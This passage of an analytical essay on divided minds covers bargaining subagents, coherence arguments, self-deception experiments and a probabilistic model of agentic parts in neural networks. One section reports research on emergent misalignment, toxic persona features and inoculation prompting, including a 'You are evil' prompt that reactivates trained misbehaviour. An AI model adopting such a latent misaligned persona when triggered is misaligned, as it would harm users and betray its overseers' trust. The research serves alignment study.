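This simple deal can fail when one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they start with anchovy three times out of four. If both give up their vetoes, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he loses anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. They then eat anchovy three quarters of the time, as they would have with both vetoes, and pepperoni the rest. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

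Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available whenever the whole prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. Without such a trio, the whole can assign the same utility to options it can't rank, and a utility function describes its preferences. So the parts have a reason to keep making deals until the whole behaves like a single agent with one utility function. The 2019 committee has no such trio among its four pizzas, but adding mushroom plus a dollar as an option would create one if the pepperoni lover still preferred pepperoni.

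The contract helps the pair only by giving them better odds beforehand. In the 50-50 case, if they start with mushroom, it gives them anchovy, which they don't jointly prefer to mushroom. If they start with anchovy, it gives them pepperoni, which they don't jointly prefer to anchovy. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the better odds in such cases. Someone who cares only about how each possible start turns out could reject the contract.

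Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and admit it is odd that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but look only at the pizza in front of them when an offer arrives. This could happen if something else, such as evolution or a designer, did the planning. Wentworth and Lorell also allow that bargaining might break down.

### Keeping preferences incomplete without paying for it

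Thornley had already proposed that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences if it never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, the woman who swapped her egg for the album refuses to buy the egg back for $100, because she earlier turned down the chance to keep it for free. In Gustafsson's four-step pump, if she has refused the album at step 3, she won't take the album minus $100 at step 4. She knows this from the start, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg without paying anything.

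The rule never makes her act against a preference, since she doesn't prefer the egg minus $100 to the album. Thornley's proof of this assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her later choices. If she doesn't know about the trades, he blames any loss on her ignorance.

Gustafsson replied that she has no reason to follow the rule when the time comes. Once she has the album, the free egg is no longer available. Her earlier chance to keep it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next. He added that better memory wouldn't help, because the problem isn't that she might forget.

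Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how capable agents will behave, particularly AI systems that people might need to shut down. Even on Gustafsson's view, keeping the album is permissible, and an agent that always keeps it won't lose money, whether or not it has a good reason to be so consistent. The objection therefore doesn't refute Thornley's claim as a prediction about minds.

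Sami Petersen answered Wentworth and Lorell directly in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another, and may choose any of the rest that is not worse than an option it had earlier. He proves that such an agent never follows a plan that is worse by its own preferences, even under uncertainty.

In the 50-50 pizza case, David and John both do better by allowing both swaps than by allowing neither, so Petersen's rule excludes vetoing everything. It permits the other three policies because none of them is better for both members than another. The agent therefore gets the benefit of the contract without deciding whether anchovy is better than pepperoni. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell's committee wastes opportunities because it looks only one step ahead and trades what it has only for something it prefers.

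In an exchange with Petersen, Wentworth objects that the agent still completes its preferences, but earlier, when it picks a plan. From then on, it acts just like an agent with complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat, but if it faced the same choice tomorrow, it might go to the water. He accepts that options the agent didn't foresee can sometimes force it to favour one unranked option over another, but he proves that some choices always stay open.

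The disagreement depends largely on what the agent can foresee, what it remembers, and what it does when two options are unranked.

| | Foresight | Memory | Unranked options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | None needed | None needed | Keep what you have |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Members know the likely offers when they sign | The contract must last | Keep what you have, unless the contract allows a swap |
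| Thornley | Knows all the trades and predicts its own choices | Remembers what it turned down | Choose either, but nothing worse than what it turned down |
| Petersen | Plans for whatever it foresees | Remembers better options it passed up | Choose any plan that no other plan beats |
| Gustafsson | Knows all the trades and predicts its own choices | Past options don't matter | Either choice is permissible |

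Petersen points out that one agent with gaps in its preferences is different from a group of agents who bargain, and that his results concern the single agent. The difference matters for a divided mind because his rule requires something that picks a plan for the whole and carries it out. In a committee, John would agree to give up his veto but then want it back if they started with mushroom.

### Parts with different beliefs

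David and John also agree about how often each offer will arrive. If John expected to start with mushroom nearly every time and David expected the opposite, they might find no odds that suited both. Wentworth and Lorell mention this gap and suggest that bets or insurance between the members might fill it.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that combine their members' probabilities separately from their members' values, then choose the option with the highest expected value. They proved that no reasonable procedure of this kind can guarantee that the group follows preferences all its members share, unless one member dictates.

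Suppose Ana runs a seminar and could invite her rival to speak. Her fair part wants the talk to succeed and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will. Her envious part wants it to flop and thinks there is a 90% chance of that. Each part values the result it wants at 10, the other result at −10, and the effort of organising the seminar at −5. For each part, the expected value of inviting him is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 5 = 3, so both want to invite him.

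Suppose that Ana as a whole averages her parts' beliefs and values. She thinks success and failure equally likely, and the parts' values for each result cancel out. That leaves only the cost, so inviting him is worth −5 to her and she doesn't do it. Giving one part more influence makes little difference. If the fair part has 70% of the weight on both beliefs and values, Ana puts the chance of success at 66%. A success is worth 4 to her and a flop −4, so the invitation is worth about 1.3 − 5 = −3.7.

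Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result in a framework that derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. If the members' beliefs and values both differ enough, a group that respects unanimity can be consistent only by adopting a single member's beliefs and values. Mongin later argued that a group needn't respect a "spurious" agreement like the one about the seminar, where the members agree for incompatible reasons. This seems right about Ana, since at least one of her parts is badly wrong about the talk, though the parts will still want to go ahead.

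A hidden second agent has its own information by definition, so it would often disagree with the rest of the mind about what will happen. Honest negotiators could narrow such a disagreement by sharing what they know, but the hidden agent can't do this without revealing what it is keeping secret.

### Whose loss a money pump measures

The woman who ends up with the same egg and $100 less has clearly lost something. That would be just as clear if one part of her loved the egg and another loved the album, because both could have used the money. Money pumps are convincing largely because money is useful for almost any aim.

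Many losses are more one-sided. Suppose Ana agrees to review her rival's paper by Friday, passes it to a colleague, and takes it back the following week. She has the same paper to review, but now she is late and the editor is annoyed. An observer who knew only her professed aims would say that her trades had left her worse off. But the delay also holds up her rival. If an envious part of her values this more than it minds the editor's annoyance, that part has gained while another has lost. By the standard of unanimity that protects the pizza committee, Ana as a whole then hasn't followed a worse plan.

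A money pump shows a defect in a divided agent only if every part counts the result as a loss. Repeated losses that make no sense given Ana's stated aims might suggest that some part of her benefits from them. But disorganised people also pass work around and take it back late, and a theorist can invent a beneficiary for any loss. It would help to know whether Ana also passes around strangers' papers and takes them back late.

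Contracts can also leave one party with a loss. David and John both gain from theirs on average, but once the pizza arrives, one of them is always worse off and would like to cancel the deal. If they start with mushroom, John gets anchovy, worth 1 to him instead of 2. If they start with anchovy, David gets pepperoni, worth 2 to him instead of 3.

### Bargaining with a part that nobody acknowledges

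To make such a deal, two people must know of each other, be able to exchange offers, and have some way to enforce their agreement. Disowning a motive removes some of these conditions.

Suppose Ana has two of her rival's papers to review, a minor note and a paper that could win a prize. She will ask for revisions to both unless her fair part and her envious part agree on something else. The table shows how much each part would gain or lose from a change.

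| Change | Fair part | Envious part |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the note | +3 | −1 |
| Reject the prize paper | −1 | +3 |
| Make both changes | +2 | +2 |

Each part would veto one of the changes if it were proposed alone, but both parts would gain from making the two together. An equally weighted sum would also favour making both. If the parts agreed to make both, Ana would therefore look like one agent who cares somewhat about fairness and somewhat about her rival's failure, and her reviews would show no sign of the division.

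Ana can't make the deal because she doesn't know there is anyone to bargain with. If she heard the terms, she would refuse them, since a reviewer who thinks of herself as fair can't knowingly reject a good paper in return for accepting a minor one. Even if she agreed, she couldn't enforce the deal, because she couldn't tell when the envious part had broken its promise.

A hidden part may have fewer difficulties, because it could know all about the conscious part. The unconscious schemer in Alexander's model lets a person do some good so that she can keep believing she is kind, a settlement that only one side knows about. Evolution or habit could also produce a settlement without any negotiation, just as a designer could fix the pizza committee's policy before the first offer. If editors had often caught Ana being harsh about minor papers, she might have learned to be fair about those without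 knowing why.

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, thought that the parts of a mind deal with one another indirectly because direct control would be dangerous. If the part that wants to work could switch off sleep, people would wear themselves out. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Kaj Sotala, 2019) quotes a passage from *The Society of Mind* in which Minsky describes getting sleepy over a problem and imagining that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. Minsky's anger kept him awake, although Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. In Minsky's terms, the part that wanted to work used anger to hold off sleep. He adds that people also try to bribe themselves with rewards but don't always keep the bargain.

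Minsky's story about evolution is speculative, but the formal debate leaves out his point that parts of a mind may be able to influence each other only through fantasies and moods. Wentworth and Lorell's members can see each other's utilities and sign any agreement they like. Parts without those abilities would find it much harder to arrange a random draw with a probability of one third. So coherence arguments give little reason to think that a disowned motive would merge with the rest of a person, and a part that can't bargain might try to silence the other part instead.

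The two papers also allow a modest test of whether the reviewer is divided. Parts that hold vetoes and can't bargain would leave both papers at "revise", whereas a single agent with the same total utilities would accept the note and reject the prize paper. If the form had "accept" ticked at the start, the vetoing parts would leave that in place. However, a reviewer in a hurry also leaves the form unchanged, so an unchanged form wouldn't by itself show that she is divided.

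### When human parts act coherently

Sotala calls someone coherent if she switches to a better way of achieving her goals once she becomes aware of it. By this standard people are often coherent. Someone who is told that doing his chores in a different order would save time will probably change the order. Some experiments reveal inconsistent choices by asking different groups the same question in different words. They find less inconsistency when the same people see both versions, because many notice the inconsistency and correct it.

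In Sotala's model, people change their behaviour when their mind as a whole thinks the change is likely enough to be an improvement, no powerful part blocks it, and they have enough time and energy to try it. The parts that block changes are often "protectors", which try to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly. The part that makes ordinary plans can't directly see what a protector fears, so it can't easily find a plan that satisfies them both.

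Sotala invents a man called Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that fails, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Eric honestly intends to do what he has promised, and apologises when he can't. People eventually stop asking him to do anything important.

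The protectors never negotiate. Each one reacts to the damage the others do, and together they produce a strategy that roughly works but has serious drawbacks. David and John would see at once that everyone could gain if Eric learned to say no. In Sotala's model, though, the strategy may still count as coherent, because the protector considers saying no a disaster and has enough influence to make the whole agent judge it that way.

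This makes the model hard to refute. Whenever someone sticks with a plan that seems worse, a theorist can say that an unseen protector considers the alternative dangerous. The same explanation could be used to defend Ana, since a protector might regard her rival's success as a threat. The model is more informative when it predicts which circumstances make people change. Sotala cites research by Redgrave and colleagues (2010) in which stress shifts people and animals from deliberate choice towards habit. Chronically stressed rats, for example, stop adjusting their behaviour when the value of an outcome changes.

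If Ana's low scores come from a habitual reaction to her rival's work, the gap should grow when she reviews in a hurry. A hidden strategist would probably do worse when rushed, because it has to work out which criticisms will do the most damage and which the editor will believe. It might still give a low score, but it would choose its criticisms less well.

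## What happens in theory when one part is suppressed

Parts that can't bargain may still try to disable each other. In a comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post about preferences that compete inside a person, a reader argues that the part that cares more about the future has the advantage. Suppose someone gets drunk at a party and can't work the next morning. Her short-term motive is to have fun and drink, and her long-term motive is to be productive. The long-term motive now has good reason to stop her from drinking in future. The short-term motive doesn't care enough about the future to fight back, so in theory it should eventually lose.

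Suppose a party is worth 10 to the short-term motive on the night, and each day of delay halves its value. A party six days away is then worth only 0.16. A promise never to drink again takes hardly any more than that from the motive, because all the later parties together add about 0.001. If blocking the promise took even 1 unit of effort, the motive wouldn't block it. On the night itself, though, it would put in up to 10 units of effort to break the promise, so the promise has to be one that she can't easily break.

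The commenter admits that many people go on drinking for years. Suppressing the motive completely is hard, and friends and advertising keep reviving it. The motive can also become less short-sighted. For example, someone who thinks of herself as the life of the party has a reason today to protect next year's parties.

A preference can also get more attention after it is overruled. The post describes Bob, a vegan who wants to be a good family member, and whose family cooks him chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, he feels guilty, and the guilt keeps his concern for animals in his mind until he does something about it, such as giving money to an animal charity. But Bob knows what he feels guilty about, whereas a disowned motive would have to influence behavior without that kind of reminder.

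### A hidden motive that plans ahead

The argument works only against a motive that doesn't plan. Suppose Ana's journal announces in October that it may start hiding authors' names from reviewers in January. A flash of envy that occurs only when she has her rival's paper to review gives her no reason to object. A hidden part that wants to hold him back for years would lose all its future opportunities under the new policy, so it should resist now. Ana might find herself arguing that reviewers need names to spot conflicts of interest.

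Against such a part, the fair part no longer has the advantage of caring more about the future, and it doesn't know there is anything to disable. Even a part that sees the problem may lack the power to act. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, for example, protectors can overrule the planning part.

Ana's objections would be suspicious if she raised them only at journals where her rival publishes. That pattern would show that her motive involves planning, but a single agent with an unacknowledged wish to see him fail would also plan ahead. The motive's survival is even weaker evidence of planning, since a motive that involves no planning could last for decades if nobody had noticed it and tried to suppress it.

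### Parts as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a way to calculate what suppressing one part does to the others, which the work described so far does not cover. They developed their model for language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, but they present people as composite agents of the same kind.

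In the model, a part is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. They represent both what the part expects and what it wants. A part that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to petting one, and acts to make that happen. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because standard training rewards a language model for giving a high log-probability to the text it learns from.

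The whole is a weighted geometric average of its parts. For two parts with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1, the whole gives outcome *o* a probability proportional to

*P*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*w*₂

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, which is a familiar aggregation rule. Here, though, the whole picks the option with the highest total most often, but not always. Any part with positive weight also has a kind of veto, because an outcome to which it gives zero probability never happens.

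A part's gain from joining is its average utility when the whole decides, minus its average utility when it decides alone:

gain of part *i* = Σ [*P*(*o*) − *P*ᵢ(*o*)] × log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Suppose Ana can only accept or reject her rival's paper. Her fair part would accept it with probability 0.8 and her envious part with probability 0.4, which are odds of 4 and 2/3. If the two parts have equal weight, the odds that Ana as a whole accepts the paper are the square root of 4 × 2/3, or about 1.63, which is a probability of about 0.62.

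- The fair part's gain is (0.62 − 0.8) × log(0.8/0.2), or about −0.25.
- The envious part's gain is (0.62 − 0.4) × log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.09.

The fair part wants acceptance and the envious part leans towards rejection, but both lose, because each gets its preferred outcome less often than it would alone. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are two outcomes and the two parts differ, at least one part loses, whatever their weights.

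For a part that someone is trying to suppress, sharing control should be compared with being silenced, not with acting alone. If the envious part had no weight, Ana would accept the paper with probability 0.8, which is worse for the envious part than 0.62. By the same measure, it is about 0.07 better off sharing control than being silenced. So a part can do worse by sharing control than by acting alone and still have reason to resist suppression.

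### When every part can gain

With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain. Lee and colleagues prove this with a construction in which every part is almost certain of one shared outcome. Each part also gives a small probability, *ε*, to a private outcome of its own, and a far smaller one (*ε*³ when there are two parts) to the other parts' private outcomes. Here is the construction applied to Ana, with *ε* = 0.1 and equal weights.

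| Verdict | Fair part | Envious part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Accept | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Reject | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

Each part gains about 0.13. Each part almost rules out the other's private outcome, so the averaging nearly eliminates both private outcomes and makes the shared outcome more likely. The same construction works for any number of parts and any weights, as long as no part has all the weight and *ε* is small enough.

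These parts gain because they have the same most likely outcome, and by the model's measure, a part does best when its most likely outcome always happens. This is a poor description of fairness and envy, though it might describe two colleagues who disagree over details. Lee and colleagues prove that at least one part must lose if each is nearly certain of a different outcome and no weight is vanishingly small.

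Two other results limit how far the parts' interests can coincide. First, the parts can never all gain if the whole takes an ordinary average of their probabilities, which amounts to drawing lots for which part decides. Second, a part that gains can itself contain a part that loses. For example, a person may benefit from belonging to a hard-working team even though her wish for sleep does not.

### Strengthening one part while the whole stays the same

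Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", named after the nasty counterpart of the kindly video-game character Luigi. Nardo (2023) claims in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a language model to have a good quality makes it easier to bring out the opposite quality. Nardo begins with Carl Jung's remark that everyone has a shadow, which grows "blacker and denser" the less it appears in conscious life. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* disputes the claim for simple qualities when the training text already contains both the quality and its opposite.

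In this theory, two parts are opposed if one tends to favour the outcomes that the other disfavours. More exactly, the covariance between their log-probabilities, calculated with the whole's probabilities, is negative. If training gives the kindly part more weight but hardly changes the model's overall behaviour, something must cancel the kindly part's extra influence. Lee and colleagues conclude that an opposed part must gain weight.

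Suppose Ana has four parts, each with its own probability of accepting her rival's paper: fairness 80%, generosity 94%, indifference 50% and envy 20%. The table shows what can happen when fairness's weight rises from 20% to 30%.

| | Fairness | Generosity | Indifference | Envy | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Envy grows | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
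| Generosity shrinks | 30% | 5% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Only indifference shrinks | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 53.5% |
| Only envy shrinks | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 57% |

If envy grows, it cancels the extra fairness, as the theorem describes. A fall in generosity can also cancel it while envy stays the same. The paper's general inequality allows for both cases, because it implies only that an opposed part gains weight or an allied part loses some.

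Lee and colleagues also state a special case with one opposed part, in which no other part loses weight. They conclude that the opposed part must gain weight. This can't happen, because the weights have to add up to 100%, so no part can gain unless another loses. The case makes sense if a neutral part may shrink, as indifference does when envy grows in the table. With only fairness and envy in the mind, one could grow only if the other shrank, and Ana's overall behaviour would have to change.

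The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that behaviour barely changes. If Ana's chance of accepting the paper is allowed to rise from 50% to about 53.5%, envy doesn't have to grow at all. If her behaviour can change freely, the extra weight on fairness can come directly from envy.

The assumption is reasonable for some language model training, because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it keeps its skills. Lee and colleagues also argue that a small enough change preserves an arrangement in which every part gains. But their proof keeps all the weights fixed and changes the parts instead. Raising Ana's chance of accepting from 50% to 60% in this way would mean raising fairness's chance from 80% to 86% and envy's from 20% to 27%, which would make her envy milder without changing its influence.

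Nobody penalises Ana for changing, and a resolution to review fairly is supposed to change her reviews. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the resolution to strengthen her envy. It also doesn't explain why thoughts people try to suppress sometimes come back more often.

Envy's extra weight also has no clear effect, since Ana accepts half the papers before and after. It would matter if something, such as a few drinks, later silenced her better motives. With fairness and generosity gone, and the other weights scaled up to fill the gap, she would accept 31% of her rival's papers under the starting weights but only 24% after envy had grown. The Waluigi effect predicts this sort of result, but the theorem covers only the weights, not what happens when some parts drop out.

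### Drawing a part out before suppressing it

Lee and colleagues also prove that drawing out an opposed part and then suppressing it can reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening the good part alone. They call this "Waluigi shattering". They again allow only a small overall change, and ask how far it can lower the probability of some harmful outcome. That depends on which changes the existing parts make possible, and drawing out a new part adds another kind.

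Suppose Ana reviews equal numbers of papers by her rival and by strangers, and is harsh to half of each group. The harmful outcome is a harsh review of her rival. If her existing parts differ only in how harsh they are in general, changing their weights can only make her kinder or harsher to everyone. Now suppose drawing out her envy adds a part that is harsh to the rival and kind to strangers. The table compares the best results in the two cases for the same small change, a root-mean-square change in log-probability of 0.1.

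| | Harsh to her rival | Harsh to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% |
| Strengthening kindness only | 45% | 45% |
| Drawing out envy, then suppressing it | 43% | 50% |

When kindness is the only part available, half of the permitted change goes to strangers, whom she was already treating as she should. Once the new part is available, she can direct the whole change toward her rival.

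The advantage comes from more precise control. It disappears if the existing parts could already be combined to produce the same change, or if what the new part adds is unrelated to the harm. The proof also omits the downsides of drawing the part out, though a reviewer who acted freely on her envy could do a lot of damage before anyone suppressed it. Ana might get the same precision without acting on her envy, by looking at a spreadsheet of her past scores and correcting only those she gives to her rival.

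### One whole, many sets of parts

The calculations so far take Ana's parts as given. But Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, can come from any number of different parts, with almost any weights chosen in advance. For instance, each of these pairs of equally weighted parts accepts the paper 62% of the time when combined.

| One part accepts | The other accepts |
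|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 3% |

The same reviews could therefore come from a mild or a violent disagreement between the parts. A theorist can even choose one part first, such as one that adores the rival, and then find another that combines with it to produce Ana's actual behaviour. Lee and colleagues welcome this flexibility, because a person may have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. But it means that no one can identify the parts from behaviour alone, much as in Ambrus and Rozen's models with unlimited selves.

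When Ana's chance of accepting stays at 50%, her reviews don't show whether envy has grown, generosity has shrunk, or neither has changed. Using the suppression theorems to claim that suppressing one part strengthened another would require independent evidence that those parts exist and that their weights correspond to something in her mind.

Lee and colleagues don't claim to have such evidence. They write that the parts need not be understandable to people or match any particular mechanism inside a trained model, and that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are "heuristic names for directions or components" in the mathematics. The parts also fall well short of hidden second agents, because the model gives them aims but no private information or tactics. Because the model uses the same probabilities for beliefs and desires, it can't represent an envious part that fully expects the rival to succeed and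 hates the idea.

Experiments on language models have looked more directly for opposed characters, or "personas". Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal "toxic persona" feature that pushes a model towards such behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features and produced bad behaviour in up to 62% of responses from well-behaved models, or brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that none of eight toxic characters, played by ordinary models, matched the misaligned models' answers to a questionnaire about morality. This suggests that the usual assistant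 character had broken down rather than given way to a hidden opposite. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories with opposed characters behaved like the one who more closely resembled an assistant. Other experiments drew out a bad trait during training by asking for it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code rarely misbehaved by default afterwards, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back. Another 2025 paper with the same main title describes a model that was trained on playful, brief answers while being asked for brevity, and later stayed playful but was hardly brief. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that the method works better when the request draws the trait out more strongly, though such requests often fail to draw it out. These methods have no separate step of suppression, so they don't test the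 shattering theorem directly, but they show that a trait can be nearly absent by default and still easy to bring out. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism by default, but all three scores rose almost to the maximum when its instructions included an invented word it had learned in training.

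## Experiments on self-deception and suppressed thoughts

Theorists can assume that a part of the mind has its own aims and information, but psychologists have to find evidence of them in real people. Most of their experiments have looked for one sign of a second agent at a time, such as knowledge that a person has but can't report, or an aim that she pursues but denies. In a separate line of research, psychologists study what happens to thoughts that people try to suppress. Many of the best-known results come from studies of a few dozen students, so it matters whether anyone has replicated them.

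### Voices that people fail to recognise

In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set four conditions for self-deception. A person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one, and have a motive for being unaware of it. They looked for all four in people listening to recordings of themselves, which some people find unpleasant.

Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin's *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* describes an experiment in which participants recorded their voices, then heard them mixed with other people's and said whether each voice was their own. Electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Their skin reacted more strongly to their own voices, sometimes even when they said the voice was someone else's. In interviews afterwards, very few could say whether they had made mistakes or what kind.

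This first experiment had 60 students. In a second, another 60 experienced either success or failure before they heard the recordings. Those who had failed were more likely to miss their own voices, while those who had succeeded more often identified other people's voices as their own. Gur and Sackeim concluded that the mistakes were motivated.

If the skin reaction showed a belief, these students had information that they couldn't report. Mele objects that the body may have a lower threshold for reacting to a voice than the mind has for forming any belief about it, even an unconscious one. Suppose a recording's familiarity to a student runs from 0 to 10, and her skin reacts above 3 but she says "that's me" only above 5. If a recording of her own voice reaches 4, her skin will react, but she will say it is someone else.

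The same explanation covers the second experiment. If failure raises the threshold for "that's me" to 6, she will miss more of her own recordings, and if success lowers it to 4, she will claim more strangers' voices as her own. Gur and Sackeim found both kinds of mistake. A motive may well have moved the threshold, but one agent with one set of evidence could make all these mistakes.

The closest thing to a replication, Gibbins and Douglas's *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), makes the original interpretation less likely. It reports nearly the same results when the voice to be recognised was not the participant's own. Mele notes that the voices belonged to acquaintances, and few people have any reason to hide those from themselves. Sackeim and Gur answered that their case also rested on the evidence about motives, but Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations for that evidence.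 More recently, Danesh (2025), in *Inconsistent Beliefs and Electrophysiological Skin Responses*, finds flaws in the experiments' methods, concepts and interpretation.

Sackeim and Gur defended themselves again in a commentary published with Mele's 1997 article, complaining that nobody could ever demonstrate an unconscious belief if only people's own reports can show what they believe. Mele replied that he accepts physiological evidence of belief in principle and doubts only this measure. Sackeim and Gur also asked, much as Sartre had, how anyone can avoid a threat without first recognising it. Von Hippel and colleagues summarise an answer that Anthony Greenwald had already suggested, which is that the mind analyses information in stages and can drop something unwelcome after a first crude look. For example, someone who throws away an unopened letter from the bank can know who sent it without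 knowing how much she owes.

Even a hidden belief about a voice would be a poor candidate for an agent, because the sweating achieves nothing. A better experiment would follow the test that pays Ana for guessing which papers are her rival's. Participants would earn a reward for picking out their own recordings, and would separately divide a prize among the speakers. If they favoured their own recordings but couldn't pick them out, that would show that hidden knowledge was affecting their choices. Hughes and Harrison (2013) came fairly close to this. They had 80 people rate the attractiveness of voices without telling them that their own were included, and people rated their own voices more highly than other people did. But familiar things tend to seem pleasant, so a hidden aim isn't needed to explain this result. The experiment would also need a round in which participants gained if their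 own voices got less money. Participants who simply liked familiar voices would still favour their own recordings in that round, whereas a hidden agent would give those recordings less.

### A healthy heart in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) reported the most famous experiment on denied aims in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. They told 38 students that the study was about how rapid changes in temperature affect the heart after exercise. Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as she could bear it, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test.

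Before the second attempt, the students were told that there are two kinds of heart and that people with the better kind live longer. Some heard that the better kind makes people tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Compared with their first attempt, the first group kept their arms in the water about 12 seconds longer, and the second group took them out about 8 seconds sooner. Tiredness or practice can't explain why the two groups changed in opposite directions.

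Changing how long an arm stays in cold water makes the heart test result look better without improving the heart, and the result looks better only to someone who doesn't notice what she is doing. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 of the 38 students denied having changed their times on purpose, and 60% of them believed they had the healthier heart. Only 20% of the nine who admitted it, about two people, believed the same. Many of the nine also softened their confession by saying that the water had changed temperature.

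These students are a lot like Ana. They had an aim and served it in whichever direction the situation required, and most then denied it. Quattrone and Tversky thought many of them believed both that they had tried to shift their times and that they hadn't. Mele replies that they needed only a wish to be healthy and a belief that a longer (or shorter) time would be a good sign. As in his law student example, such a wish and belief can guide a person without her knowing it. On this reading, each student is one agent who is wrong about how hard she tried. The results don't rule this out, since the students consciously knew everything they needed to produce the shift.

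Tversky later described self-deception in a way that is closer to Mele's. According to Stanford University News Service, he compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know. He called self-deception "a failure to transmit information" more than a contradiction between two beliefs, and departments can fail in this way without trying to deceive each other.

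In the second experiment, 315 students read one of two theories about an election and said whether they would vote. One theory let students treat their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too, and more of the students who read it said they would vote. A single vote had the same effect under both theories. People will therefore act to produce a good sign even when the action isn't embarrassing, so this habit doesn't depend on a hidden motive.

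Some of the students who denied trying may have lied, since they had nothing to lose by it. In Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely (2011), people who took a test with the answers printed at the bottom scored well, then predicted that they would do about as well on a second test, which they could see had no answers. They predicted too high a score even when doing so lost them money, so they apparently believed in their own ability. An undivided person could form this belief by forgetting how often she had looked at the answers.

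Later experiments have adapted the cold-water study. In Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman's *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), women who were told that pain tolerance predicted the future quality of their skin changed how much pain they tolerated, but their ratings of their own effort moved in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly measured self-control. Fernbach and colleagues explain both results with a single agent. People are unsure how much of their behavior comes from choice and how much from causes outside their control, so they divide the credit in whatever way suits them. A woman who lasts 12 seconds longer might attribute the extra time mostly to her skin, when it came mostly from effort.

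This explanation works only where there is room for doubt. *Self-deception requires vagueness*, by Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, reports four experiments in which people followed dots on a screen as fast as they could. Some were told that speed was a sign of high intelligence, others that it was a sign of low intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed came in vague words rather than exact figures. A hidden agent that needed a cover story might also give up when the figures would expose it, so the result is compatible with both accounts. It does suggest that Ana might deceive herself less if her scores depended on exact criteria instead of words she can stretch, such as "rigorous".

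In another commentary on Mele's article, the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel predicted that hypochondriacs would shift their times towards the *unhealthy* result, because they value the attention that illness brings. Testing this would be a good way to confirm that an aim produces the shift, but it wouldn't show that the aim belongs to a separate part of the mind.

### Cheating with an excuse

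Von Hippel and colleagues gave 108 students two sets of tedious sums on a computer. They told the students that a fault in the program would reveal the answer to anyone who didn't press the space bar in time, and that the experimenter couldn't tell when this happened. The students had ten seconds to press it for the first set but only one for the other, which was still enough time but short enough to give them an excuse for not pressing it.

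The students also did two unfamiliar tasks and were told that they had succeeded at one and failed at the other. Those who then rated the successful task as more important also saw more answers in the fast set than their behaviour in the slow set predicted. Von Hippel and colleagues found the same link in two further experiments, the last of which ruled out several other explanations. However, they did not directly measure whether a student knew that she was pressing late on purpose. A single agent who likes easy sums and doesn't look closely at her own reaction time would behave the same way.

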